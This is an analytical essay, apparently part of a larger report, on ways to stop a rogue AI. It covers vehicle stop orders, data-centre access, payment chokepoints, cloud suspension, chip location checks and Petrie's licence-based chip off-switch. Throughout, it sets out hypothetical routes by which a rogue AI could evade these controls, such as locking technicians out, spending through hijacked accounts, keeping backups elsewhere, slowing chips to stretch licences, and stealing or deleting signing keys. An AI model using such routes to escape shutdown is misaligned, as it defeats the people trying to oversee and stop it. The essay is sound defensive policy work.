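
The Oslo test shows a weakness in relying on a stop order. Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to protect because it had a single outside link, which the operator could cut or delay. Cutting the link would protect the bus from a hostile manufacturer, but would also block the manufacturer's stop order if an AI had taken control on board. An expiring permission, like the daily renewal of a UBC Okanagan card, avoids this problem because the machine stops unless its permission is renewed, so it doesn't need to receive a stop order. However, the whole fleet stops if the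 authority is down for longer than the permission lasts.

Ruter's buses have human drivers and, by Ruter's own comparison, about the same functionality as a 2016 car. An AI that gained access to a bus's systems could at most strand it. Ruter expects the risk to grow as vehicles take over more of the driving. Stopping driverless vehicles also leaves them wherever they are. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Wants Firefighters to Move Its Cybercab With a Touchscreen During Emergencies* (2026) reports that when Tesla began offering rides in its driverless Cybercab in Austin, firefighters questioned how they would move a stalled one. People who disabled a large fleet to contain an AI might block roads that they and ambulances needed.

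In a data centre, the power and cooling controls are the equipment to protect. Withdrawing the AI's access to them would not stop it from computing, but would help technicians keep the ability to switch the machines off. The order of events matters, as it did in Germany, because if the AI changed the credentials first, the technicians would be locked out and would have to find the circuit breakers.

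### Whether people would just break in

A locked door is a much weaker obstacle than a missing signing key. A few people with the right tools can get through most doors, but no amount of effort will produce a valid signature without the key. How much electronic locks matter in a takeover depends on how the delay they cause compares with the time available.

Suppose technicians need an hour to reach a data centre, 20 minutes to force a locked door and half an hour to power down the machines. Suppose also that there is a deadline after which a shutdown is too late, perhaps because the AI has copied itself elsewhere. The locked door changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between 90 and 110 minutes after the technicians set out. Any earlier and they would fail even with the door open; any later and they would succeed despite the delay. If the deadline were equally likely to fall at any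 time in the next 24 hours, a 20-minute delay would change the result about 1% of the time, and a five-hour delay about 21%.

These numbers are invented, and good measurements of the real ones are hard to find. Some badges failed during Facebook's outage of more than five hours, but that time included travel and a gradual restart, so it does not show how long the doors alone delayed anyone. The German case shows more clearly how the time was spent. Once Limes Security had devices in hand and a method, the final search for the password took 45 minutes, and the firm had the building working again within another 30 minutes. Everything before that, including appeals to manufacturers who could not help, took most of the several weeks.

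At a door, too, somebody would probably have to realise that the lockout is hostile and convince someone entitled to order a break-in. A technician whose badge has just stopped working looks like an intruder. Michigan Tech tells people locked out during an outage to call a public safety officer, and UBC Okanagan asks people without a working card for identification before a guard escorts them in. Such guards are a good remedy for a broken system, but if they trust the authority's records, they will enforce a hostile lockout just as the lock does, and they can also call the police.

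The delay also matters more when an AI runs in many places. If it runs in 20 data centres and the team at each one has an independent 95% chance of getting in on time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. One missed site could be enough for the AI to survive. A captured enterprise system would lock every team out at once.

Technicians might avoid the doors by cutting the electricity from outside. The fail-secure locks would stay shut, but that would not matter once the machines stopped. However, data centres have batteries and backup generators, often with fuel for a day or more, so forcing the door would probably be quicker unless the technicians could reach those too.

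## Payments

A card terminal is also a verifier. Most doors check a local list of who may enter, but most card terminals send each purchase to the customer's bank for approval. A refusal can therefore take effect within seconds, and several organisations that handle the request can issue one.

### From the terminal to settlement

Suppose the employee buys lunch for $12. She holds her card to the terminal, and the card's chip produces a code for this purchase only, using a secret key that her bank also holds. The terminal sends the code and the amount to the shop's bank, which passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network identifies her bank from the card number and forwards the request to it. Her bank checks the code, her balance, the state of her account and the risk of fraud, then sends its answer back along the same route. This usually takes a second or two.

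No money has moved yet, because her bank has only promised to pay. Later the shop submits its sales, the network adds up what the banks owe one another, and the banks settle the difference. If Bank A's customers spent $10 million at shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spent $9 million at shops that use Bank A, then Bank A pays $1 million, ignoring fees. Nobody can separate the employee's lunch from the total at this stage, so a refusal to settle would affect everyone at her bank.

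| Point | Who decides | Whom a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Card chip | The customer's bank, through limits it wrote on the chip | One cardholder, mainly when the terminal is offline |
| Terminal | The shop and its bank, through the settings | Anyone with a type of card the shop doesn't take |
| Shop's bank | Its own staff and software | One shop, which can then take no cards |
| Card network | The network company, or a government with power over it | A card, a bank or a whole country |
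| Customer's bank | Its own staff and software, or a government or court that can give it orders | One customer |
| Settlement | The central bank or commercial bank that holds the banks' accounts | Every customer of a bank |

Someone who wanted to shut out a country would go to the card network, but to shut out a named opponent they would go to the opponent's bank, because the network mostly receives card numbers.

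When a customer's bank is down, the network can approve or decline payments on its behalf, within limits the bank has set. Small payments are therefore fail-open. If a bank froze an account without telling the network, the network might approve a purchase from that account during an outage.

### Identity checks and freezes

Before opening an account, a bank runs a know-your-customer check, asking for proof of identity and comparing the name with sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks who the real owners are. Afterwards, it watches the account for suspicious payments. An AI can avoid the check by using the account of someone who has already passed it.

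Freezing an account goes further than cancelling a card. The money still belongs to the customer, but she can't spend, transfer or withdraw it. If the employee's bank froze her account, her wages could still arrive, but her rent payment would fail.

People can hold and spend stablecoins without a bank, but the largest issuers can freeze them. A stablecoin is a digital coin that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The holder keeps it at an address on a shared ledger and spends it with a secret key. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, built a list of blocked addresses into their coins' software, and coins at a blocked address cannot move. In August 2022, after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hid where cryptocurrency came from, Circle froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to it. The US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires the issuers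 it covers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

A stablecoin's issuer has more power than a bank in one respect, because it can block the coin at any address in the world, provided it knows which address to block. A customer whose bank freezes her account may still have an account elsewhere. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it on the ledger, although shops and exchanges can refuse it.

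### Paying without a connection

Some cards can approve a purchase without contacting the bank. The terminal checks the bank's signature on the card's data, and the chip tracks spending since the card was last online. When the total reaches a limit set by the bank, the chip requires a connection. If that limit were €150, a thief with a cancelled card could spend up to €150 before the cancellation took effect. A login token limits the same kind of risk with an expiry time instead of a spending limit.

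Many banks and shops don't allow offline purchases. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card during an outage. Even when a card works offline, the shop collects its money from the bank later, so a hostile authority could refuse to pay. Shops would presumably stop accepting cards once they heard about it.

The planned digital euro would remove this dependence for small payments. It is a digital form of central bank money, and its offline function would let people load it onto a phone or card and pass it directly to a nearby device. The central bank could refuse to load money onto a device or accept it back, but it could not stop an offline payment between two people.

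Stajano (2025), in *Open problems about the forthcoming financial infrastructure of the digital society*, points out that bits are easy to copy, so someone could spend the same digital money twice. An online system can prevent this by checking a ledger, but an offline one has to rely on tamper-resistant chips and limits on how much each device can hold. Stajano argues that no digital currency can have every desirable property at once, and he singles out the conflict between privacy and the ability to trace criminals. He also mentions that China has tested digital yuan that expire, which shows how much control an issuer can build into money.

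Nobody can use the digital euro yet. In April, holding limits and privacy rules were still in dispute (Pitz, *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro*, 2026). On 19 November, negotiators ended more than 14 hours of talks without a deal (Coinlabs, *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole*, 2026, citing the Italian news agency ANSA). They could not agree on whether people sanctioned by another country but not by the EU should have access. A pilot is due in the second half of 2027. If the law passes, the digital euro could be first issued in 2029 (EconoTimes, *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules*, 2026).

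Offline payment, like a metal key, would be easier for people to use than for software. A rogue AI would need a helper to hold the phone, and the limit on each device would restrict how much money that helper could carry.

### How control of a hub becomes power

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a company or government comes to hold this sort of power over people far away. They argue that it starts with ordinary business decisions. Banks prefer a network that other banks already use, so a network with a small lead tends to pull further ahead. Once nearly everyone has joined, a bank that leaves on its own loses contact with the rest, and a rival network has to persuade many banks to move together. Most payments end up passing through a hub. A government with authority over the hub can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut someone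 off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The main financial example is SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT doesn't move money, but it authenticates the banks at either end, so it is an authentication authority. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that the bank now called Citibank was developing. SWIFT became a much larger hub than the one they had feared, growing from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in 2016, when they sent more than 6.5 billion messages.

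In March 2012 the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, including Iran's central bank, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnecting them became a priority for Iran's negotiators and a key part of the later nuclear deal.

Farrell and Newman's argument applies only if a government has authority over the hub and has laws and agencies suited to using it. The United States, for example, had authority over the big internet companies but few legal means of making them cut off another country. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium and kept a copy of its records in Virginia, so Farrell and Newman expected America and Europe to be able to use it as a chokepoint "so long as they agree". But in 2018 SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, although the EU objected. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but the American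 threat alone seems to have been enough.

The theory is about governments, and it applies less well to an AI or a small group that stole the hub's own credentials. A thief would need no legal authority over SWIFT, so the laws that restrain a government would offer little protection. But a thief would probably lose the cooperation of the hub's staff and member banks once they learned who was giving the orders, while a government can count on keeping it.

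### Canada in 2022

Canada's experience suggests that a government can shut people out of the payment system without a hub. In early 2022, protesters against pandemic rules blocked border crossings and filled central Ottawa with trucks. The government used the Emergencies Act for the first time, and an order under it took effect on 15 February.

The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and payment firms to stop serving anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in the banned protests. It applied to firms that hold accounts or that start, authorise, clear or settle transfers, which includes most of the points in the table above. The Logic reported that banks could freeze accounts without a court order. Nobody could sue them for complying.

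A Finance Canada official testified that firms froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth about C$8 million, according to a transcript published by openparliament.ca. The firms relied largely on information from the police. One payment firm accounted for C$3.8 million, so the rest averages roughly C$15,000 per product. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) gives an earlier, slightly lower count of 246 products as of 23 February, the day the government revoked the order. Firms had begun unfreezing accounts on 21 February and finished by the 24th.

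Public Safety Canada credits the order with disrupting the protesters' funding. It is hard to tell how much that mattered, because police cleared central Ottawa during the same few days. Competing firms shut out the people on a police list within days, using their existing systems.

The courts took much longer. A public inquiry found the emergency declaration "appropriate", according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court review of emergency declaration not redundant after Rouleau Inquiry report*, but in January 2024 the Federal Court ruled it unreasonable and beyond the government's legal powers. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) upheld that ruling in January 2026. It also found that the order breached the right against unreasonable searches by requiring firms to report customers' property to the authorities without a warrant. That finding did not cover the freezing itself. The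 docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* records that the court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear an appeal. Deadlines for written arguments run into May 2027.

No freeze lasted more than nine days, and the first ruling against the government came almost two years later, too late to help anyone who couldn't pay rent that February. The rulings may still make the next government more careful.

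### Russia after 2022

Domestic card payments in Russia continued after foreign companies withdrew from the country. Before the withdrawal, on 21 March 2014, Visa and Mastercard had blocked the cards of three Russian banks without notice after American sanctions over Ukraine, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. That year Russia's central bank set up a national card system, which launched its own brand, Mir. From 2015 the national system also processed purchases made inside Russia with Visa and Mastercard cards.

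In late 2021, Mir had only 25.7% of the market, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). Yet when Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, Russians could still use those companies' cards at home. Mastercard (2022) first announced that it would no longer support the cards "inside or outside of Russia". A day later it added a note explaining that domestic payments ran through a switch operated by the central bank, and that it would be unable to block them.

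The refusal did stop Russian cards from working abroad and in foreign online shops. Inside Russia, services that depended on other American companies were also vulnerable. Interfax's *NPCS to ensure sanctioned banks' Mastercard, Visa cards continue working in Russia* (2022) reported that the operator of the national system expected customers of sanctioned banks to lose Apple Pay and Google Pay, though their plastic cards would still work. The EU also had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022, but it spared some that handled energy payments, because cutting them off could have hurt European countries that still needed Russian gas.

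This evidence supports Farrell and Newman's main point, since whoever ran the switch had the power to refuse payments, whatever logo was on the card. It also counts against the idea that hubs are always slow to replace. Russia replaced its domestic hub in about a year because a government, unlike a commercial rival, can order every bank to move at once. Replacing the international hub has proved much harder. Russia also had eight years between the first block and the second, and someone planning a takeover would be unlikely to give that much notice.

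Russia moved the chokepoint in domestic card payments from two American companies, Visa and Mastercard, to its own central bank. Visa and Mastercard cards still run on the national system, but their share of the market had fallen below 17% by May 2026. According to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System*, 88.9% of retail turnover was cashless in early 2026.

### Letting an AI agent pay

An agent with the employee's card details can already spend her money, but in 2025 payment and technology companies began introducing arrangements designed for agents.

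Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses spending mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. A mandate proves that the user gave permission, but the money still moves by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. If the payment is by card, the user's bank can refuse it even though the mandate's signature is valid.

Mastercard and Visa issue stand-in card numbers for individual agents. The card industry calls these numbers tokens, although they can last much longer than the tokens used for logins. The bank or network can cancel an agent's number without affecting the employee's own card, just as an agent's separate login can be cancelled without affecting the employee's.

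Banks and card networks cannot cancel a direct stablecoin payment. Under x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent's software signs a payment from its own address. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze that address, and a company that holds the address's secret key for the agent can refuse to sign. But anyone can create a new address without an identity check, so an agent that loses access to an address loses little beyond the coins in it.

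Agents can also spend much faster than people can react, so a limit set in advance is more dependable than the power to cancel. If the employee puts $200 in her agent's stablecoin wallet, the agent can lose at most $200, even if no one freezes the address in time.

### Refusing payment to a rogue AI

Refusing a rogue AI's payments does more to stop it from growing than from surviving. To take invented figures, renting 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost it $48,000 a day. If it could spend $500 a day through each hijacked bank account before the bank noticed, it would need 96 accounts at a time, and would have to replace them as banks froze them. Keeping one copy running on eight chips would cost $384 a day, which a single account would cover. Any limit on spending per account will have a similar effect.

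A few workers and suppliers might accept cryptocurrency from an AI, but most want ordinary money. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally have to run know-your-customer checks, so banks and exchanges could make it difficult for an AI to pay a large workforce.

An AI that has already broken into enough machines doesn't need to pay for them. If it uses other people's accounts, the bank has to work out which ones, and freezing them punishes their owners. If its customers or helpers deal in bitcoin, there is no issuer to block the payments. Cloud companies often bill business customers after the month in which they used the machines, so a rogue AI using a well-regarded company's account might compute for weeks before a payment failed.

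Blocking everyone's payments to stop one AI would rarely make sense. In a country as cashless as Russia, it would interrupt most shopping but wouldn't affect an AI that has its own machines.

Watching the AI's payments may be more useful than blocking them. Farrell and Newman describe how the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist networks after the attacks of September 2001. An AI that rents machines leaves a similar trail leading to the companies that own them, and freezing its payments too early could end the trail before investigators had found all the machines. Once investigators know where the machines are, they can ask the companies to switch them off without waiting for a bill to go unpaid.

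## Cloud accounts and chip licences

Companies that rent out computers can already switch them off. A cloud customer usually rents virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share the provider's hardware. The provider runs control software that can start, pause or delete any of these machines. When the provider suspends an account, the software stops the account's machines and rejects requests for new ones. The customer's passwords normally give no access to this software. A rogue AI that had taken every administrator's credentials at a customer company could lock the staff out of their cloud servers, but the provider could still stop the machines.

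Suspension is less effective against a customer who can go elsewhere. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. Other companies could recognise Parler and turn it away, but they would not recognise an AI renting under someone else's name.

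A provider can also cut off the wrong customer. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a setting blank a year earlier. More than 600,000 members could not see their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups it kept with another provider, and a rogue AI could prepare for suspension in the same way.

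### Knowing who is renting

A cloud provider could run the same kind of know-your-customer check as a bank before renting out AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes such checks in its plan for a "pause button", a set of controls meant to halt the training of dangerously powerful AI models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that stricter checks on chip buyers can expose hidden owners.

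American law on identity checks for cloud customers is patchy. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule by mid-2025. A rule on remote access to servers with AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that this rule concerns countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that the chipmaker Nvidia plans to implement it worldwide. Providers can hardly limit remote access without knowing who their remote customers are, so the rule gives them a reason to check identities.

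These measures apply to foreign customers, mainly because of concerns about China. They would not catch an AI that used the account of a respectable American firm. A law that covered only the biggest customers would also miss small users. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run, but an AI that only kept one copy of itself running on eight chips would stay far below any such limit.

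### What a chip can prove about itself

Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant verifier which chip it is and what software it has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its software, signs the fingerprint and the number with its key, and sends back the result. The verifier compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

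A company could keep a stolen AI model from running elsewhere by releasing the model's decryption key only to machines that report the right software fingerprint. This would help less against an approved model that went rogue, because the software, and so the fingerprint, would be the same as before. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) hope that chips could also report how much computing and what data a training run used without exposing trade secrets, but they treat this as a research problem.

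Attestation also makes it possible to check where a chip is. GPS signals do not get through data centre walls well and are easy to fake, so the leading method measures signal delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets its answer in five milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km. It therefore cannot be in Hainan, in the far south of China, which is almost 2,000 km away.

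Timing a signal from one landmark places the chip somewhere within a circle, and using several landmarks narrows the area to where their circles overlap. Operators can narrow it further by allowing for the slower speed of signals in glass fibre and the detours that cables take. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this makes the estimate easier to fool, because an owner with an unusually direct connection would answer faster than expected, making the chip seem closer than it is. An owner can also delay the answer, which makes the location less certain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst about any chip they can't locate, although a congested network would then get honest owners into trouble.

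Someone who copied the secret key out of a chip could answer location checks from anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to recognise each GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) by tiny physical differences instead of a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but much less useful for finding a rogue AI's machines, since a circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,250 square miles.

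Cost is not a serious obstacle to location verification, because even the higher estimates are tiny next to the price of the chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate may be realistic, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers.

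### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or similar tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Eight House members introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill's main purpose is to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. As drafted, it allows inspections, company declarations, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online.

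It was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Scott's was the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing had objected in July.

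The chip industry has opposed the bill. In July 2025 trade groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains of a Catch-22, because the trade groups want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone has to deploy it. Transformer adds the commercial objection that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese makers such as Huawei.

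Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he raised the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and notes that this is one lawmaker's account. Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it.

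Nvidia's conduct has since made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses data from the servers as well as signal delay. Such tracking is now hard to call untested. But most of those chips presumably belong to customers with nothing to hide, so tracking them is little evidence of how well the checks would work against a smuggler.

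The bill would let officials locate a chip but not disable it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip "without due process" and leaves slowing chips down for later study. Nvidia rejects kill switches altogether. After China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and should not, because hackers could exploit such a permanent flaw. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its argument is good and applies to every design in the rest of this section.

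Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect.

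### Licences that a chip checks for itself

A chip licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops working or slows down. O'Gara and colleagues call the general scheme offline licensing. The licence allows a certain amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts how much the owner has used, and another circuit restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. The chip checks the signature itself, so it needs to contact the authority only to get a new licence. The daily staff cards at UBC Okanagan work in a similar way.

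Simple measures would stop the most obvious cheating. The signature prevents forgery, a serial number on each licence prevents an owner from using it twice, and a device number ties the licence to one chip. Parts of this already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock extra features on processors its customers already have, and many personal computers only load startup software that has a valid signature.

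Licences could also limit how many chips work together. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. If chips encrypted this traffic, an authority could limit the size of a group by controlling access to the keys. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised chips might connect two groups and defeat the limit. Even if the limit held, it would do more to prevent someone from training a new model than to stop an existing one, which needs far fewer chips to run.

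### Petrie's embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed design. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that used the security hardware already in chips. That version would be quicker to introduce, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single point. The newer design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

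A block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on, and then works through these steps:

1. The block generates a random number 128 bits long.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
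5. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block permits.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet, but it still stops working when its allowance runs out. Restarting the chip doesn't get around this, because its allowance resets to zero.

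The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers. Petrie estimates that a million chips with a thousand blocks each would use 36 trillion licences in five years, but his inputs give about 3.7 trillion. The chance that a new number matches an old one is therefore about 1 in 10²⁶, which is lower than he says.

The blocks would take up very little of a chip. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, since checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and the rest of the circuit adds a little more. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

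Having so many blocks makes physical attack much harder. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip. The chance of disabling a thousand in a row without damage is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That assumes the attempts are independent, but a design flaw shared by all the blocks would let an attacker defeat them together. So Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including one without cryptography.

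That design relies on a long secret that the block shares with the authority. Each licence must include 50 bits of the secret, chosen by the block's random number. If the secret had 10,000 bits and the block received a hundred licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know about half the secret by the end. An eavesdropper trying to forge a licence would then know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block accepted one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year.

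Redundancy can cause problems for honest owners too. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and a single failure spoiled the chip's results, about 1 chip in 1,000 would be faulty. Petrie expects that the methods chipmakers use to check their other circuits would keep such faults under control.

The design also treats everything on a chip alike. If a hospital's software and a rogue AI share a chip, refusing the licence stops both. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular AI models. This would let the authority be more selective, but it would also reveal what people were running.

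### Two billion licences a day

By Petrie's figures, a million chips with a thousand blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would require the authority to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Ordinary servers can sign licences at that rate, but the secure hardware that Petrie recommends for protecting keys is often slower, so the authority would probably need several of these devices.

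Restarts are a bigger problem. Because every allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100 million new licences after a power cut. An authority that could sign only 23,000 a second would take 72 minutes to issue them, even if it served no one else. If all million chips restarted together, issuing their licences would take 12 hours. A similar rush of requests slowed Google's recovery in June 2025, so a sensible authority would build in ample spare capacity.

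People could not review two billion requests a day one by one, so software would have to check them against a list of chips or customers. Anyone who could edit that list would have much the same power as someone who held the signing key.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose each allowance covers a day of full-speed work, and each chip tops it up every 12 hours. A chip then always has between 12 and 24 hours left. If the authority refuses to renew the licences of chips running a rogue AI, the AI can keep computing for at least 12 hours. A hospital's chips also keep working for at least 12 hours if the authority has an outage. The two times are the same because the chip gets no new licence in either case, so any reserve that protects the hospital also gives the AI more time.

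The table applies the same arithmetic to other lengths, again for a million chips with a thousand blocks each. It assumes that chips renew when half the allowance is used up.

| Full allowance | Longest outage that stops no chips | How long a refused AI keeps running | Licences per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 48 billion |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 2 billion |
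| 1 week | 3.5 days | 3.5 to 7 days | About 290 million |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days | About 67 million |

With the shorter licences, an outage as long as some that have already happened could stop many chips. Google's login service failed for 47 minutes in December 2020. An outage of that length would have stopped more than half the chips if they had one-hour licences, and one as long as Facebook's, which lasted over five hours, would have stopped them all. Chips with one-day licences would have kept running through both, but about 30% of them would have stopped in an outage as long as the one that locked out Snowflake's customers for fifteen and a half hours in 2021.

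The harm from a stoppage would depend on what people used the chips for. A hospital's patient records run on ordinary computers, which would keep working, but software that reads scans might stop. A bank's fraud detection system might stop too, and the bank would have to choose between approving payments unchecked and blocking them. As hospitals and banks hand more work to AI, a short outage does more damage and the case for longer licences gets stronger. But a more capable AI could presumably do more with the extra days a longer licence allows.

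Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. Whether that is too long depends on how quickly people need to cut off a rogue AI (discussed in the next section). The AI might also make a licence last longer by slowing the chip down. Each licence allows a set number of operations, so a day's allowance would last four days at a quarter of the chip's normal speed. A limit in hours would prevent this, but the chip would need a tamper-proof clock.

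Giving hospitals longer licences than other users would protect patients, but it would also make hospitals' chips the most attractive for an AI to take over. Alternatively, an unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. A hospital could then run its urgent scans first, but a rogue AI would also keep running, only more slowly.

### Stolen keys, deleted keys and broken networks

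Petrie lists three risks outside the chip, and each would give someone else some control over the off-switch. Anyone who stole the signing key could make unlimited licences. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable every chip that relied on it. Anyone who cut the connection between the chips and the authority would stop the chips when their allowances ran out, without needing a key.

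A thief with only a copy of the key could keep a rogue AI's chips running but could not stop anyone else's, because the authority would go on issuing licences. If the thief also destroyed the authority's copies, the authority could no longer issue them. An AI that held the only remaining copy could keep licensing its own chips while everyone else's licences expired, and the owners of those chips would have no other authority to apply to.

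Recovery would be harder than after the theft of a login service's key. The payroll firm could install a replacement key, but Petrie's design wires the public key into the chip so that nobody can alter it. A stolen key would therefore work for as long as the chips did. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, the theft of one key would affect a tenth of the chips.

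Petrie also recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, which protects against deletion but gives thieves more targets. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance a year of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance of losing them all in a year is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is 4.9%. To guard against theft, he proposes threshold control, which the section on dividing control considers.

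A broken network is the easiest of the three to repair. Petrie proposes using satellite links or carrying the data on a storage device. The random numbers from one chip with a thousand blocks take up 16 kilobytes, so the requests from 100,000 chips would easily fit on a memory stick. Someone could drive it to the authority and bring the licences back, provided the trip took less time than the chips had left on their current licences. Either method would get around a cut cable, but neither would help if the authority itself were hostile.

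### The chips already in use

Petrie's off-switch is only a proposal, and existing AI chips do not have it. A software update cannot add it, because the security blocks are part of the circuit. Petrie notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing the older chips takes even longer. The plan also needs the cooperation of the leading chip designers, and Nvidia opposes kill switches.

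Growth in computing power would reduce the share provided by unlicensed chips fairly quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the off-switch from a certain date, unlicensed chips would provide half of the total after ten months, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. Huawei's chips and others made outside the scheme would add to the unlicensed share.

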